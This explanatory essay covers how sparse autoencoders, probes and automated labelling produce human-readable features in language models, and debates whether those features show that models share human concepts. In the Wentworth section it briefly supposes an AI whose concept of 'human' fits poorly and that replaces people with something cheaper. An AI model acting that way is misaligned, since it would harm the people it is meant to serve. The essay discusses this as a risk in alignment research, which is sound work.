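# Human-readable features in neural networks as evidence of shared concepts

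## What features are and how they get their names

In neural network research, a feature is a unit in a network, or a direction in the numbers it computes, that researchers think represents one thing, such as a curved line in a picture, a surname in a text, or the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature counts as human-readable when a person or a language model can give it a short description that passes some test. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from language models, and the readable ones have become evidence in a dispute about concepts.

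Some people take the large number of readable features as a sign that AI models form the same concepts as humans. Others reply that researchers look for familiar features and present those, so the collection reflects the people who assembled it. A third view is that models have concepts of their own for which people have no words. Judging between these views requires knowing how researchers get from a network's numbers to a phrase like "legal terms", because the disagreements are mostly about particular steps in that process.

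### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. In a language model, each piece is a token (a word or a fragment of a word). In Pythia-70M, a small language model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the list has 512 entries, so we can picture it as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the entries, and the point's position along it is a single number.

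In the simplest case, each entry, or neuron, stands for one thing by itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, including ones for curves and dog heads. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle visual property, they generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. These neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them has 25 possible readings.

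Language models have the same problem, and it is probably worse in them. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* collects several such findings, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. A network could therefore give each of several thousand features its own direction, but the features would interfere: when one is present, the activation also shifts a little along the directions of others. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. If there are more features than neurons,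 some neurons must contribute to several features, which makes them polysemantic.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their networks compressed a list of made-up features into a shorter list of numbers and were trained to reconstruct the original list. The researchers set how often each feature was present and how heavily an error on it counted. When a network had two numbers to store five features that were present most of the time, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, at other angles. This happened only in networks with a final step that sets negative values to zero, because that step can filter out small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

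Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, and the existence of polysemantic neurons doesn't prove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The idea that features are straight directions is also a hypothesis. According to the survey, the evidence supports it for some concepts and contradicts it for others.

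### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that no single neuron marks, someone has to find the directions. The tool that most researchers have used is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each of these units is a latent. In a formula:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b

Here x is the activation, dⱼ is the direction that belongs to latent j, and zⱼ is a number, zero or above, for how active latent j is on this input. The vector b is a constant offset, which some versions omit. The directions stay the same for all inputs and only the z values change. The autoencoder computes them from x in one step:

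z = ReLU(Wx + c)

where W and c are learned weights and ReLU is the operation that replaces every negative number with zero.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum small, averaged over a great many activations, with x̂ for the rebuilt activation:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. In practice it never reaches zero, and what the reconstruction leaves out matters later. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity and is weighted by λ, a value the researcher sets. The autoencoder could reduce this penalty without using fewer latents by shrinking all the z values and stretching the directions to compensate, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1. Some replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without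 explanations*, kept the 32 most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero.

A small case with invented numbers may help. Suppose activations have just two entries, and an autoencoder has learned an offset b = (1, 1) and three latents with these directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

Three directions share two dimensions, which is a small example of superposition. The first entry of the activation changes whenever any of the three latents is active, so anyone who studied that entry alone would find it polysemantic.

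Suppose a word has the activation x = (0, 2.75). Subtracting b leaves (−1, 1.75). The dot product of this with each direction is −1 for latent 1, 2 for latent 2 and −0.8 for latent 3. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only latent 2 is active, with z₂ = 2. The rebuilt activation is b + 2d₂ = (−0.2, 2.6). It differs from x by 0.2 in the first entry and 0.15 in the second, a squared error of 0.0625.

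An exact answer, with z₁ = 0.3125 and z₂ = 2.1875, has zero error but raises the total activity from 2 to 2.5. At λ = 0.2, the rough answer with one latent has a loss of 0.0625 + 0.4 = 0.4625, which is lower than the exact answer's 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.2625 and 0.25, so the exact answer is better. Even with the same data, then, how many latents are active on a word, and to some extent what each of them appears to respond to, depends on a setting that a person chose.

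Real autoencoders are much larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses one with about 131,000 latents for a single layer of Gemma 2 9b, a Google language model. In all the paper's autoencoders, fewer than 60 latents were active at a time. The paper calls the latents "features", as many papers do. Using that name assumes that each latent matches something the model uses, which is still an open question. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly. Its activity must predict the presence of a concept and must also affect what the model does about that concept.

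### Probes

Probing, an older technique, works in the opposite order, starting with a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher gathers words for which the answer is known, records the network's activation for each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the answer from the activation. The classifier is often a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and turns it into a probability. If it does well on words left out of training, the activations contain information about whether a word is a noun, though the network may not use it.

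Researchers choose a concept before they train a probe for it, so a probe can't find a concept that nobody thought of. A long record of successful probes partly reflects which concepts researchers chose to test, and it would be weak evidence that a network's concepts in general resemble human ones. Sparse autoencoders appeal to people in this dispute largely because they are trained without a list of concepts, and nothing in their training formula refers to meaning. A latent may turn out to respond to surnames even though nobody specified surnames in advance. People decide what to call the latent only after training.

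### From latent to label

Automated labelling goes back to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons and then scored its own descriptions. Others soon applied the method to latents. Paulo and colleagues built a typical version.

They begin by running a large body of text through the model, 10 million tokens in their case, and recording where each latent is active. Some latents drop out already at this point. In the large Gemma autoencoder about 15 percent were not active anywhere in that sample, so there was nothing to name them by. (With longer passages the share fell to 5 percent.)

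Next they pick 40 passages on which a latent is active, each 32 tokens long, and mark the tokens that activate it. They give these passages to a language model, Llama 3.1 70b, along with the strength of the activity, and instruct it to describe concisely what the passages have in common. For one latent, which was active on phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return", where a person might have written "going back".

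The label depends on which 40 passages are shown. If they are the ones that activate the latent most strongly, the label tends to be short and specific, fitting those passages well but missing much of what the latent responds to more weakly. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths lead to broader labels, sometimes so broad that they mean very little.

The last step is to test the label on passages the labeller did not see. A scorer, usually another language model and occasionally a person, predicts the latent's behaviour. The literature has three common tests that use the label and one that does not.

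| Test | What the scorer receives | What the scorer has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a passage | Predict how active the latent is at each token | Correlation between predicted and true activity |
| Detection | The label and several passages | Decide for each passage whether the latent is active anywhere in it | Accuracy |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Decide for each passage whether the marked tokens are those on which the latent is active | Accuracy |
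| Intruder scoring | Five passages and no label | Pick the one passage on which the latent is not active | Accuracy, where guessing gives 20 percent |

Simulation is the original test, from the OpenAI project. Cunningham and colleagues used it on their latents. The label "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and one about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that predictions from the label were slightly negatively correlated with what the latent did. That label sounds as sensible as the other two, which is a fair reason to test labels.

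Simulation is also expensive, because the scorer must produce a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as replacements at a fifth of the cost or less. They advise using both, because the two methods catch different faults. For example, a label that names the right words but misses the context in which they matter can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

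Intruder scoring doesn't use a label. Paulo and Belrose take four passages that activate a latent to a similar degree and add an intruder from the passages that activate other latents. They highlight tokens in all five, choosing them at random in the intruder, so that the highlighting doesn't give the intruder away. They chose this design partly because a bad score on the other tests may be due to a poor label. They also reject the assumption that a latent is interpretable only if its meaning fits into a few words. In their view, it is enough that a person can grasp the pattern and tell what belongs to it. A latent could therefore pass intruder scoring even if every label tried for it failed, which is relevant to arguments about concepts without names.

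In another variant, used in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads only the label and writes five texts that should activate the latent and five that should not. The score depends on how the latent responds to them. None of these tests is fully reliable. For fuzzing, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes how a rule that ignores the label can get most of the stored test items right.

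### What would make a concept shared

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives one reason to expect a network's features to match human concepts. It holds that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, converge on similar concepts because of how the world is structured. *Natural Abstractions*, a long essay that summarises and criticises his work, explains the reasoning with the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse can use the cat's position and direction of movement, but not the position of each hair, because effects that small are lost before they reach the mouse. Nearly any creature or machine that had to predict the cat would be in much the same position, so they would all end up tracking roughly the same few quantities. Wentworth also makes a mathematical claim that such abstractions capture information which many parts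 of the world carry redundantly, but the dispute about features depends only on the claim of convergence. The essay calls the evidence from machine learning mixed. Separately trained networks often develop similar internal structure, but researchers have also found features that appear in one network and not in its counterpart.

Convergence would make it likely that readable features are shared concepts, but we would still need a definition of a shared concept. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) offers the clearest proposal in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He describes concepts by what they do, without settling what they are. They let people sort things, so somebody who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly well what is a metro and what isn't. They also enable people to do things. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums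 she has never met before. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

From these two roles he derives two conditions for saying that some part of a network represents a concept:

- Coactivation: the part is active when the network receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes what the concept does in the network's prediction.

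His own example is addition. A part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary sums. Both conditions allow for degrees, since perfect representation is rare.

A label alone meets neither condition. Somebody wrote it after looking at a sample of texts on which the latent was active, and such a sample can show that the concept tends to be present when the latent is active. Coactivation concerns the reverse, whether the latent is active when the concept is present. Checking it requires gathering instances of the concept, including those outside the latent's sample. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that is active only on apostrophes, and "apostrophes" would be a natural label. Yet the latent does not respond to all apostrophes, because other latents respond to the ones in "I'll" and "don't".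 A high detection score helps somewhat, since that test includes passages on which the latent is inactive, but passages picked at random will seldom contain an instance of a rare concept that the latent missed.

The functional role is harder to determine, because the labeller has seen only inputs. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and "full stops" would be an equally accurate label in both cases. To find out, researchers have to change the neuron's activity and observe the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe latent, the model's score for a following "s" fell more than the score for any other token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent for possessives and for words like "let's". Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma that is easy to describe only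 by its effect on the output. Raising it makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

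## The case that readable features show shared concepts

The optimistic case began with networks that classify images. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they presented as speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second was that people can also rigorously study and understand circuits, the small groups of features and connections that carry out part of a network's computation. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

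If universality holds, a curve detector found in one network should also appear in others. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that networks with different designs and training data form the same features, much as animals of different species have similar bodies. He found it even more remarkable that the circuits recur, with the same weights connecting matching neurons.

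Universality only concerns how networks resemble each other, so optimists rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis to connect networks' features to human concepts. Wentworth gives the example of image-generating networks, some of which develop a simple internal representation of trees, sometimes a single unit. These networks could in principle have represented trees as countless unrelated facts about patches of green and brown. Wentworth thinks they find the same summary that people use because it is a good one.

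AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, presents a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers aliens and superintelligent machines. It reports that very different AIs seem to develop basically the same abstractions, increasingly so as they become more capable, though it calls the available measurements crude. If the hypothesis is true, even a very powerful AI would think in terms that people can understand, so researchers could inspect its reasoning and perhaps edit its goals.

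### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The evidence that persuaded many people came from a language model and involved concepts more abstract than visible things like curves and trees. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic then offered to the public. They chose that layer because they expected it to hold abstract features. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents.

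One of these latents is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check whether it responded to the bridge or just its English name, the researchers took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, this latent had the highest average activity of any latent. It was also active on images of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone.

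This is stronger evidence than a label that fits a sample of English passages. The Greek sentence shares hardly any characters with the English one, and a picture has no words, so the bridge is the obvious thing they have in common. The researchers also started from instances of the concept, as Freiesleben's coactivation condition requires. But this was a small check on one concept, and they acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to measure how reliably latents respond to text that matches their labels. For the other condition, functional role, their evidence was that raising the latent's activation made the model write about the bridge.

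Other latents respond to things that have no fixed appearance. One was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on typing errors in English prose. It also responded to division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. A programmer would call all of these coding errors bugs. The researchers didn't claim that the latent responds to every kind of bug, and they suspected that many other latents also respond to bugs.

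Another latent is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on a function called "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, but not when it defined "bar" as multiplication. It was even active when "bar" did no adding but called another function that did. The name was the same in each case, so the latent must depend on what the function does.

Some latents are active on both code and images. The latent for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, was also active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. The latent for insecure code was also active on images of people getting past security measures. People recognise these similarities too, which are in purpose and would not be apparent from the pixels or vocabulary.

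The relations between latents also looked familiar. The researchers measured how close the directions of two latents, d and e, are by their cosine similarity:

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. The latents around one for immunology formed separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and techniques such as vaccination. Near a latent for inner conflict, the latent for balancing trade-offs was close to the one for legal conflict and relatively far from those for guilt and emotional struggle.

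The autoencoder's training formula doesn't reward it for putting related latents close together, so the arrangement probably comes from the model's activations. This supports the case for shared concepts, because a single latent might match a human word by luck, but a whole neighbourhood with the right distances is less likely to. Still, nearness needn't reflect meaning alone. The neighbourhood of immunology also included a cluster about legal and social immunity, which shares the word "immunity" but has little to do with disease.

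Templeton and colleagues chose latents such as the bridge latent because they were straightforward to interpret, and said that these did not represent the whole set. Other people drew stronger conclusions from the paper.

### The failed prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, had taken nearly the opposite view in 2022. In his *List of Lethalities*, he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He thought that even if people could see past the numbers inside GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, they would very likely find "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking".

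Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, quoted this passage about three weeks after the Sonnet results came out. He was looking for the smallest difference in belief that would explain his other disagreements with Yudkowsky, and his best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky were right, people could not faithfully translate their concepts into an AI's own terms. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would then use its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted that concept but took fewer resources. Interpretability would yield weak correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth wrote that a 99 percent probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right on this point at about 10 to 20 percent.

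A commenter under Wentworth's post argued that there was already "pretty conclusive evidence" for Wentworth's side. Anthropic had extracted the abstractions from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI had recently done the same for models up to GPT-4, and the commenter considered most of what they found obviously natural to a human. If the inside of a language model were as alien as Yudkowsky had described, a method with no list of human concepts to work from should have found mostly things that nobody could recognise. Instead, it found many recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The commenter didn't find this very surprising, since the models had learned from text that people wrote.

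Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, answered that most latents have no simple explanation that predicts when they are active. The commenter conceded that the evidence was preliminary and inconclusive, but still thought it was far from what one would expect of something incredibly alien. The commenter thought the links from the bridge to Alcatraz, San Francisco, other bridges and tourist destinations looked like a more abstract version of WordNet, a database that connects English words by meaning.

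The commenter added that a model's concepts need not be the same as ours. It would be enough for the model to have our concepts along with others. People would then have a relatively short description in the model's terms, and the model could understand what they want. This answers Wentworth's worry quite directly, because the danger he described comes from very long translations, which people would have to specify more precisely when trying to instil them in the AI. Extra concepts do not by themselves lengthen the translation of a human one. A comparison from the same discussion is that a physicist who has learned relativity can still solve a school mechanics problem without it.

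If the superset claim is true, a model could have many concepts that humans have no names for, as well as the familiar ones, without weakening the optimists' practical hopes. But the claim would only establish that a model can represent what people want, not whether it acts on it.

### What the alien view ruled out

A finding counts against a view only if the view made it unlikely. Bayes' rule states this exactly. Let A be the alien view, S the view that models share our concepts, and E the discovery of many familiar features:

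P(A | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | S)] × [P(A) / P(S)]

The ratio on the left compares the two views after the discovery, and the last ratio compares them before it. The middle ratio compares how probable the discovery was under each view, and it alone determines how much the discovery changes the comparison. But several different views are called A, and the probability of E differs greatly among them.

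Researchers found a direction in a language model that is active for the same bridge in several languages and in pictures. That discovery would have been unlikely if the 2022 passage were literally true and almost nothing in a language model translated into human thinking.

In the comments, Wentworth gave an even more extreme toy model, an AI that represents the whole world directly as quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by predicting what would follow each sound it might make and choosing the sound with the best result. It would never need the concept of a bridge or a person. We might not be able to distinguish it from an AI that thinks as we do by conversation alone, which is a good reason to look inside. We would not expect to find a simple direction for the Golden Gate Bridge there. Sonnet has one, so it does not seem to resemble this AI, though Wentworth did not expect real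 AIs to work that way either.

Milder doubts about shared concepts are compatible with readable features. One participant rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis and still expected powerful AIs to understand people perfectly well. On this account, human concepts predict the world with some error, and to predict it with far less error, a system has to use different ones. It could still represent our concepts as part of its model of how people think. Familiar features would then be no surprise, and the real divergence would appear only in systems that predict the world much better than we do, so Claude 3 Sonnet's features can hardly test this view.

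Another participant compared us to a baby looking at an adult's brain. The baby might recognise a few familiar things when the matching neurons became active, but the adult's goals would remain utterly foreign to it. If this view is right, we should still find some readable features, so evidence against it would have to come from everything else in the model.

Wentworth's remark about weak correlations also implies that labels might fit the texts that people took them from and then fail elsewhere. The Sonnet results are some evidence against this, since an interpretation based on text also held for images, which the autoencoder had never received. But Sonnet can already handle pictures and foreign languages, whereas Wentworth was worried about AIs far more powerful than people, acting in circumstances unlike those of their training.

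An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 80 percent to shared concepts, 10 percent to the strong alien view and 10 percent to a mild one. Suppose the chance of finding familiar features is 90 percent if concepts are shared, 5 percent on the strong alien view and 80 percent on the mild one. Finding them lowers the probability of the strong view from 10 percent to less than 1 and leaves the mild view at about 10. Someone who had put all 20 percent on the strong view would have good reason to become almost certain that concepts are shared.

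The optimists' view should also be open to refutation. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the colour system developed a concept of blue, we probably wouldn't count that against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the other system never received the information. That excuse is fair, but a language model's inputs differ from a person's in many ways, so a similar excuse would be available for many mismatches. The more mismatches can be excused this way, the less a match confirms the hypothesis.

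Wentworth is wary of this kind of evidence. Asked in a thread on *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform* whether another machine learning result supported his hypothesis, he replied that it did in the technical sense of raising the probability. But he said the right way to think about such a result in practice is "it's probably irrelevant", because he assumes by default that researchers who write empirical papers aren't measuring what they think they're measuring.

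### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth's post, published the day after it, is one of the milder versions of the case. He expected an AI's concepts to line up noticeably with ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected more divergence in concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals.

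His example was "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. He allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough for a mapping to exist. But he counted human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it. These concepts matter most for making an AI safe, so finding that an AI shares our concepts of electrons and bridges would offer little reassurance.

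He raised a separate concern that current training methods could not reliably make an AI pursue any chosen goal, even if the AI had a suitable concept of it. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth doubted it, because he didn't expect those methods to work either.

One reader compared the reply with the 2022 passage and found the difference stark, but couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind or was just being more careful in conversation. The answer makes little difference to the failed-prediction argument. The Sonnet findings count against the 2022 wording, but most of the displayed latents are for things like bridges, countries and diseases. These are parts of the world that a model has to predict, and in the reply Yudkowsky expects agreement about them.

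The boundary between reflective concepts and others is less clear than it looks. A list of examples in the discussion classed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Someone objected that whether a couple counts as married depends on who is judging, since a Catholic priest may say after an annulment that the two were never married. Another participant pointed out that predicting people requires modeling what goes on inside them, so a good predictor should represent human values quite explicitly, whatever its own values are.

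Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself, noted which latents were most active, and removed those that also responded to similar questions about the weather. The remaining latents related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised.

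These ideas are very human, though Yudkowsky expected the most alien ones here. But stories about robots and ghosts are also part of what the model learned to predict, so he could accept all of these latents without changing his view. A reflective concept in his sense would track something about the model's own processing, such as which problems are hard for it, and the experiment wasn't designed to detect that. The researchers also warned that they didn't know how the model uses these latents. For example, it might use the emotion latents to generate a statement that it has no emotions.

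Wentworth returned to the reply about a year and a half later. He had come to think that corrigibility might not be a reflective concept, but he agreed with Yudkowsky about "easy to understand". He thought an AI might well form that concept to predict people, though he wasn't confident it would, and he wouldn't expect the AI to use it internally as a person does. Whether a person finds a textbook easy to understand can affect whether they keep reading it. A model could have a latent that picks out exactly the textbooks people call easy without relying on that latent in its own work.

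## The case that readable features are a biased sample

A latent usually reaches readers after several rounds of selection. An autoencoder has to extract it, researchers have to pick it out from thousands or millions of others, a person or a labelling model has to find a name for it from the texts that activate it most, and the researchers have to choose to include it in their paper. Sceptics argue that each step, even when done honestly, favours features that look familiar, so readers would see mostly human-like concepts even if the rest of the network contained nothing like them.

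### Extraction and search

Training pushes a sparse autoencoder towards linear directions that are active on few inputs. If a model represents something in another form, or as a quantity that varies on almost every word, the autoencoder may split it across many latents or miss it. Autoencoders do miss a lot. Bushnaq estimates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of brief forum posts, that when researchers replace the real activations at one layer with the reconstruction, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

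This loss biases the sample only if the missing features are harder to name than the extracted ones. Nobody has a list of the missing features to check, but there is some reason to suspect that they are. The sparsity penalty favours features for things that are absent from most text, and most things with their own names, such as particular bridges, fit that description.

The choice of method may add to the bias. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research by Räuker and colleagues, warns that highlighting the best results could steer the field towards methods that fail on complex processes. Some of what a network computes is probably easier for people to understand than the rest, and a method that works only on the easier part will still produce attractive examples.

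Researchers then search the extracted latents for something they can name. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main experiments on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights are public. They needed a counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, with a clear meaning and a normal pattern of activity. From more than 30,000 latents in one layer, they selected one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". That was a sensible choice for a replication, but this kind of search can't turn up latents that nobody can name. Across all 32 layers, they found over 150 latents whose labels mention coffee, out of about a million. In a set that large, a search for an everyday topic could easily succeed even if the great majority of latents made no sense.

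A forum user who had been reading earlier work complained in *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* that researchers implicitly define features in human terms, as if networks should process images and text as people do. The question received no answers.

### The strongest activations

A latent can be active on thousands of passages, but people often look at the few on which it is most active, and these may be unlike the others. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 autoencoders, wrote that latents very commonly have excellent top examples and terrible weaker ones, so his team's online viewer shows a random selection of active examples before the strongest.

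Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that even a neuron's top examples can suggest several unrelated meanings. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of particular songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling objects out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have confidently assigned the neuron a single meaning.

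Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. But the patterns often changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections. Randomly chosen directions had patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 cases.

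This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and to have something in common, whether or not the direction represents it. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different group in each collection.

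According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), someone could deliberately build an image network in which the pictures that most strongly activate a unit give a false idea of what it does. This doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such units.

### Labels and published examples

A labelling model is trained on human language and instructed to describe what some passages have in common, so it will normally produce a phrase that people understand, whatever passages it receives. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that was active on 96.67 percent of tokens, far too often for it to pick out climate change. Another, active on 93.88 percent, had a label about accountability and oversight in institutions. A reader who sees only the labels would count both as human concepts. Labelling therefore hides the possibility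 that a latent has no suitable name, either because it has no meaning or because its meaning doesn't fit into a phrase.

People are generous labellers too. In the BERT experiment, one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not in 11 of the random sets, in addition to the 4 where both saw one. At least one person therefore found a pattern in about half of the sets that the researchers had drawn by chance. (Some of these patterns were probably real, since sentences from the same source tend to share topics.)

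In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compared visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they expect in an inkblot. They warned that visual inspection can also lead to cherry-picking, intentional or not. One of their main examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. Earlier work had found that many of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter unconnected to the network. The maps looked right because edges stand out to people. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that such methods gave researchers the answer they hoped for, whether or not it was true.

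Researchers also choose which latents to print. Ronge and colleagues complain that presentations of autoencoder results tend to show the most successful features and leave the proportion of less interpretable ones unclear. They think companies have a special duty to report fully when they study their own models, because outsiders can't audit the work. They also point out that Marks and colleagues originally promised demonstrations on "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value" in a paper whose 2025 update no longer contained these words. Ronge and colleagues take this as a sign of growing awareness, though the wording could have changed for other reasons.

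This complaint dates back to at least 2022, when *Toward Transparent AI* called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and said that researchers often mistake a plausible hypothesis about a neuron for a conclusion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) says it is "easy to mislead yourself" in interpretability.

A biased sample doesn't imply that researchers hid anything, and Templeton and colleagues said openly that their examples were not representative. The critics' examples are also hand-picked. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative study and offer their examples to caution against hasty generalisation. Their main concern is controlling a model through its features, and a few failures are a good reason to worry about that. But we can learn as little about the overall proportion of readable features from a few failures as from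 a few successes.

### Gao's verdict

In June 2024, in the discussion under Wentworth's post, Gao said he thought many people were "heavily overrating" how well humans could explain the latents of even the best autoencoders. By his standard, a latent is explainable if people have a procedure they can understand that predicts exactly which tokens it is active on.

Latents can look readable and still fail this standard. A latent may stay inactive on texts that fit its description, as Gao's team found with a neuron that seemed to respond to the word "stop". Or the description may identify the right context but not predict which words in it activate the latent. Gao's team often found latents that were active only on certain words within a context, such as financial news articles, and could not explain well why those words activated them.

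He also proposed a test of a whole autoencoder. Researchers would predict each latent's activity from its best explanation, feed the predicted values into the rest of the model, and measure how much worse the model became at predicting text. He expected almost all existing autoencoders to score terribly, but the test was too expensive to run.

Gao thought the problem grew worse as autoencoders became larger, because the explanations became more specific. But his paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), reports that several measures of quality, including how explainable the patterns of activity are, generally improve with size. These claims are in tension, though explainability can improve with size and still be poor.

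Gao's standard is also very strict. Human concepts have borderline cases, and two people who share the concept of a software bug will disagree about some programs. A latent could fail an if-and-only-if test and still be a fair match for a concept, especially under Freiesleben's conditions, which allow for degrees. So Gao's verdict weakens the claim that researchers have shown a match, but gives little support to the claim that none exists.

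Another commenter in the same discussion took roughly that position, judging the results "some evidence, but weak" in either direction. This commenter doubted that autoencoders extract all the abstractions in a layer and that the extracted features map faithfully onto human concepts, and added that even if both were true, the features might not combine as human concepts do.

### What selection does to the evidence

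Hand-picked readable features are weak evidence that models share our concepts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80 percent of a model's features are nameable if models share our concepts, and 20 percent if they don't. A team extracts a million features and publishes thirty readable ones that it chose by hand. It had about 800,000 to choose from if concepts are shared and about 200,000 if they aren't, so it could easily have found thirty either way. The probability of seeing thirty readable features in the paper is practically 1 in both cases, so seeing them gives readers no reason to change their minds.

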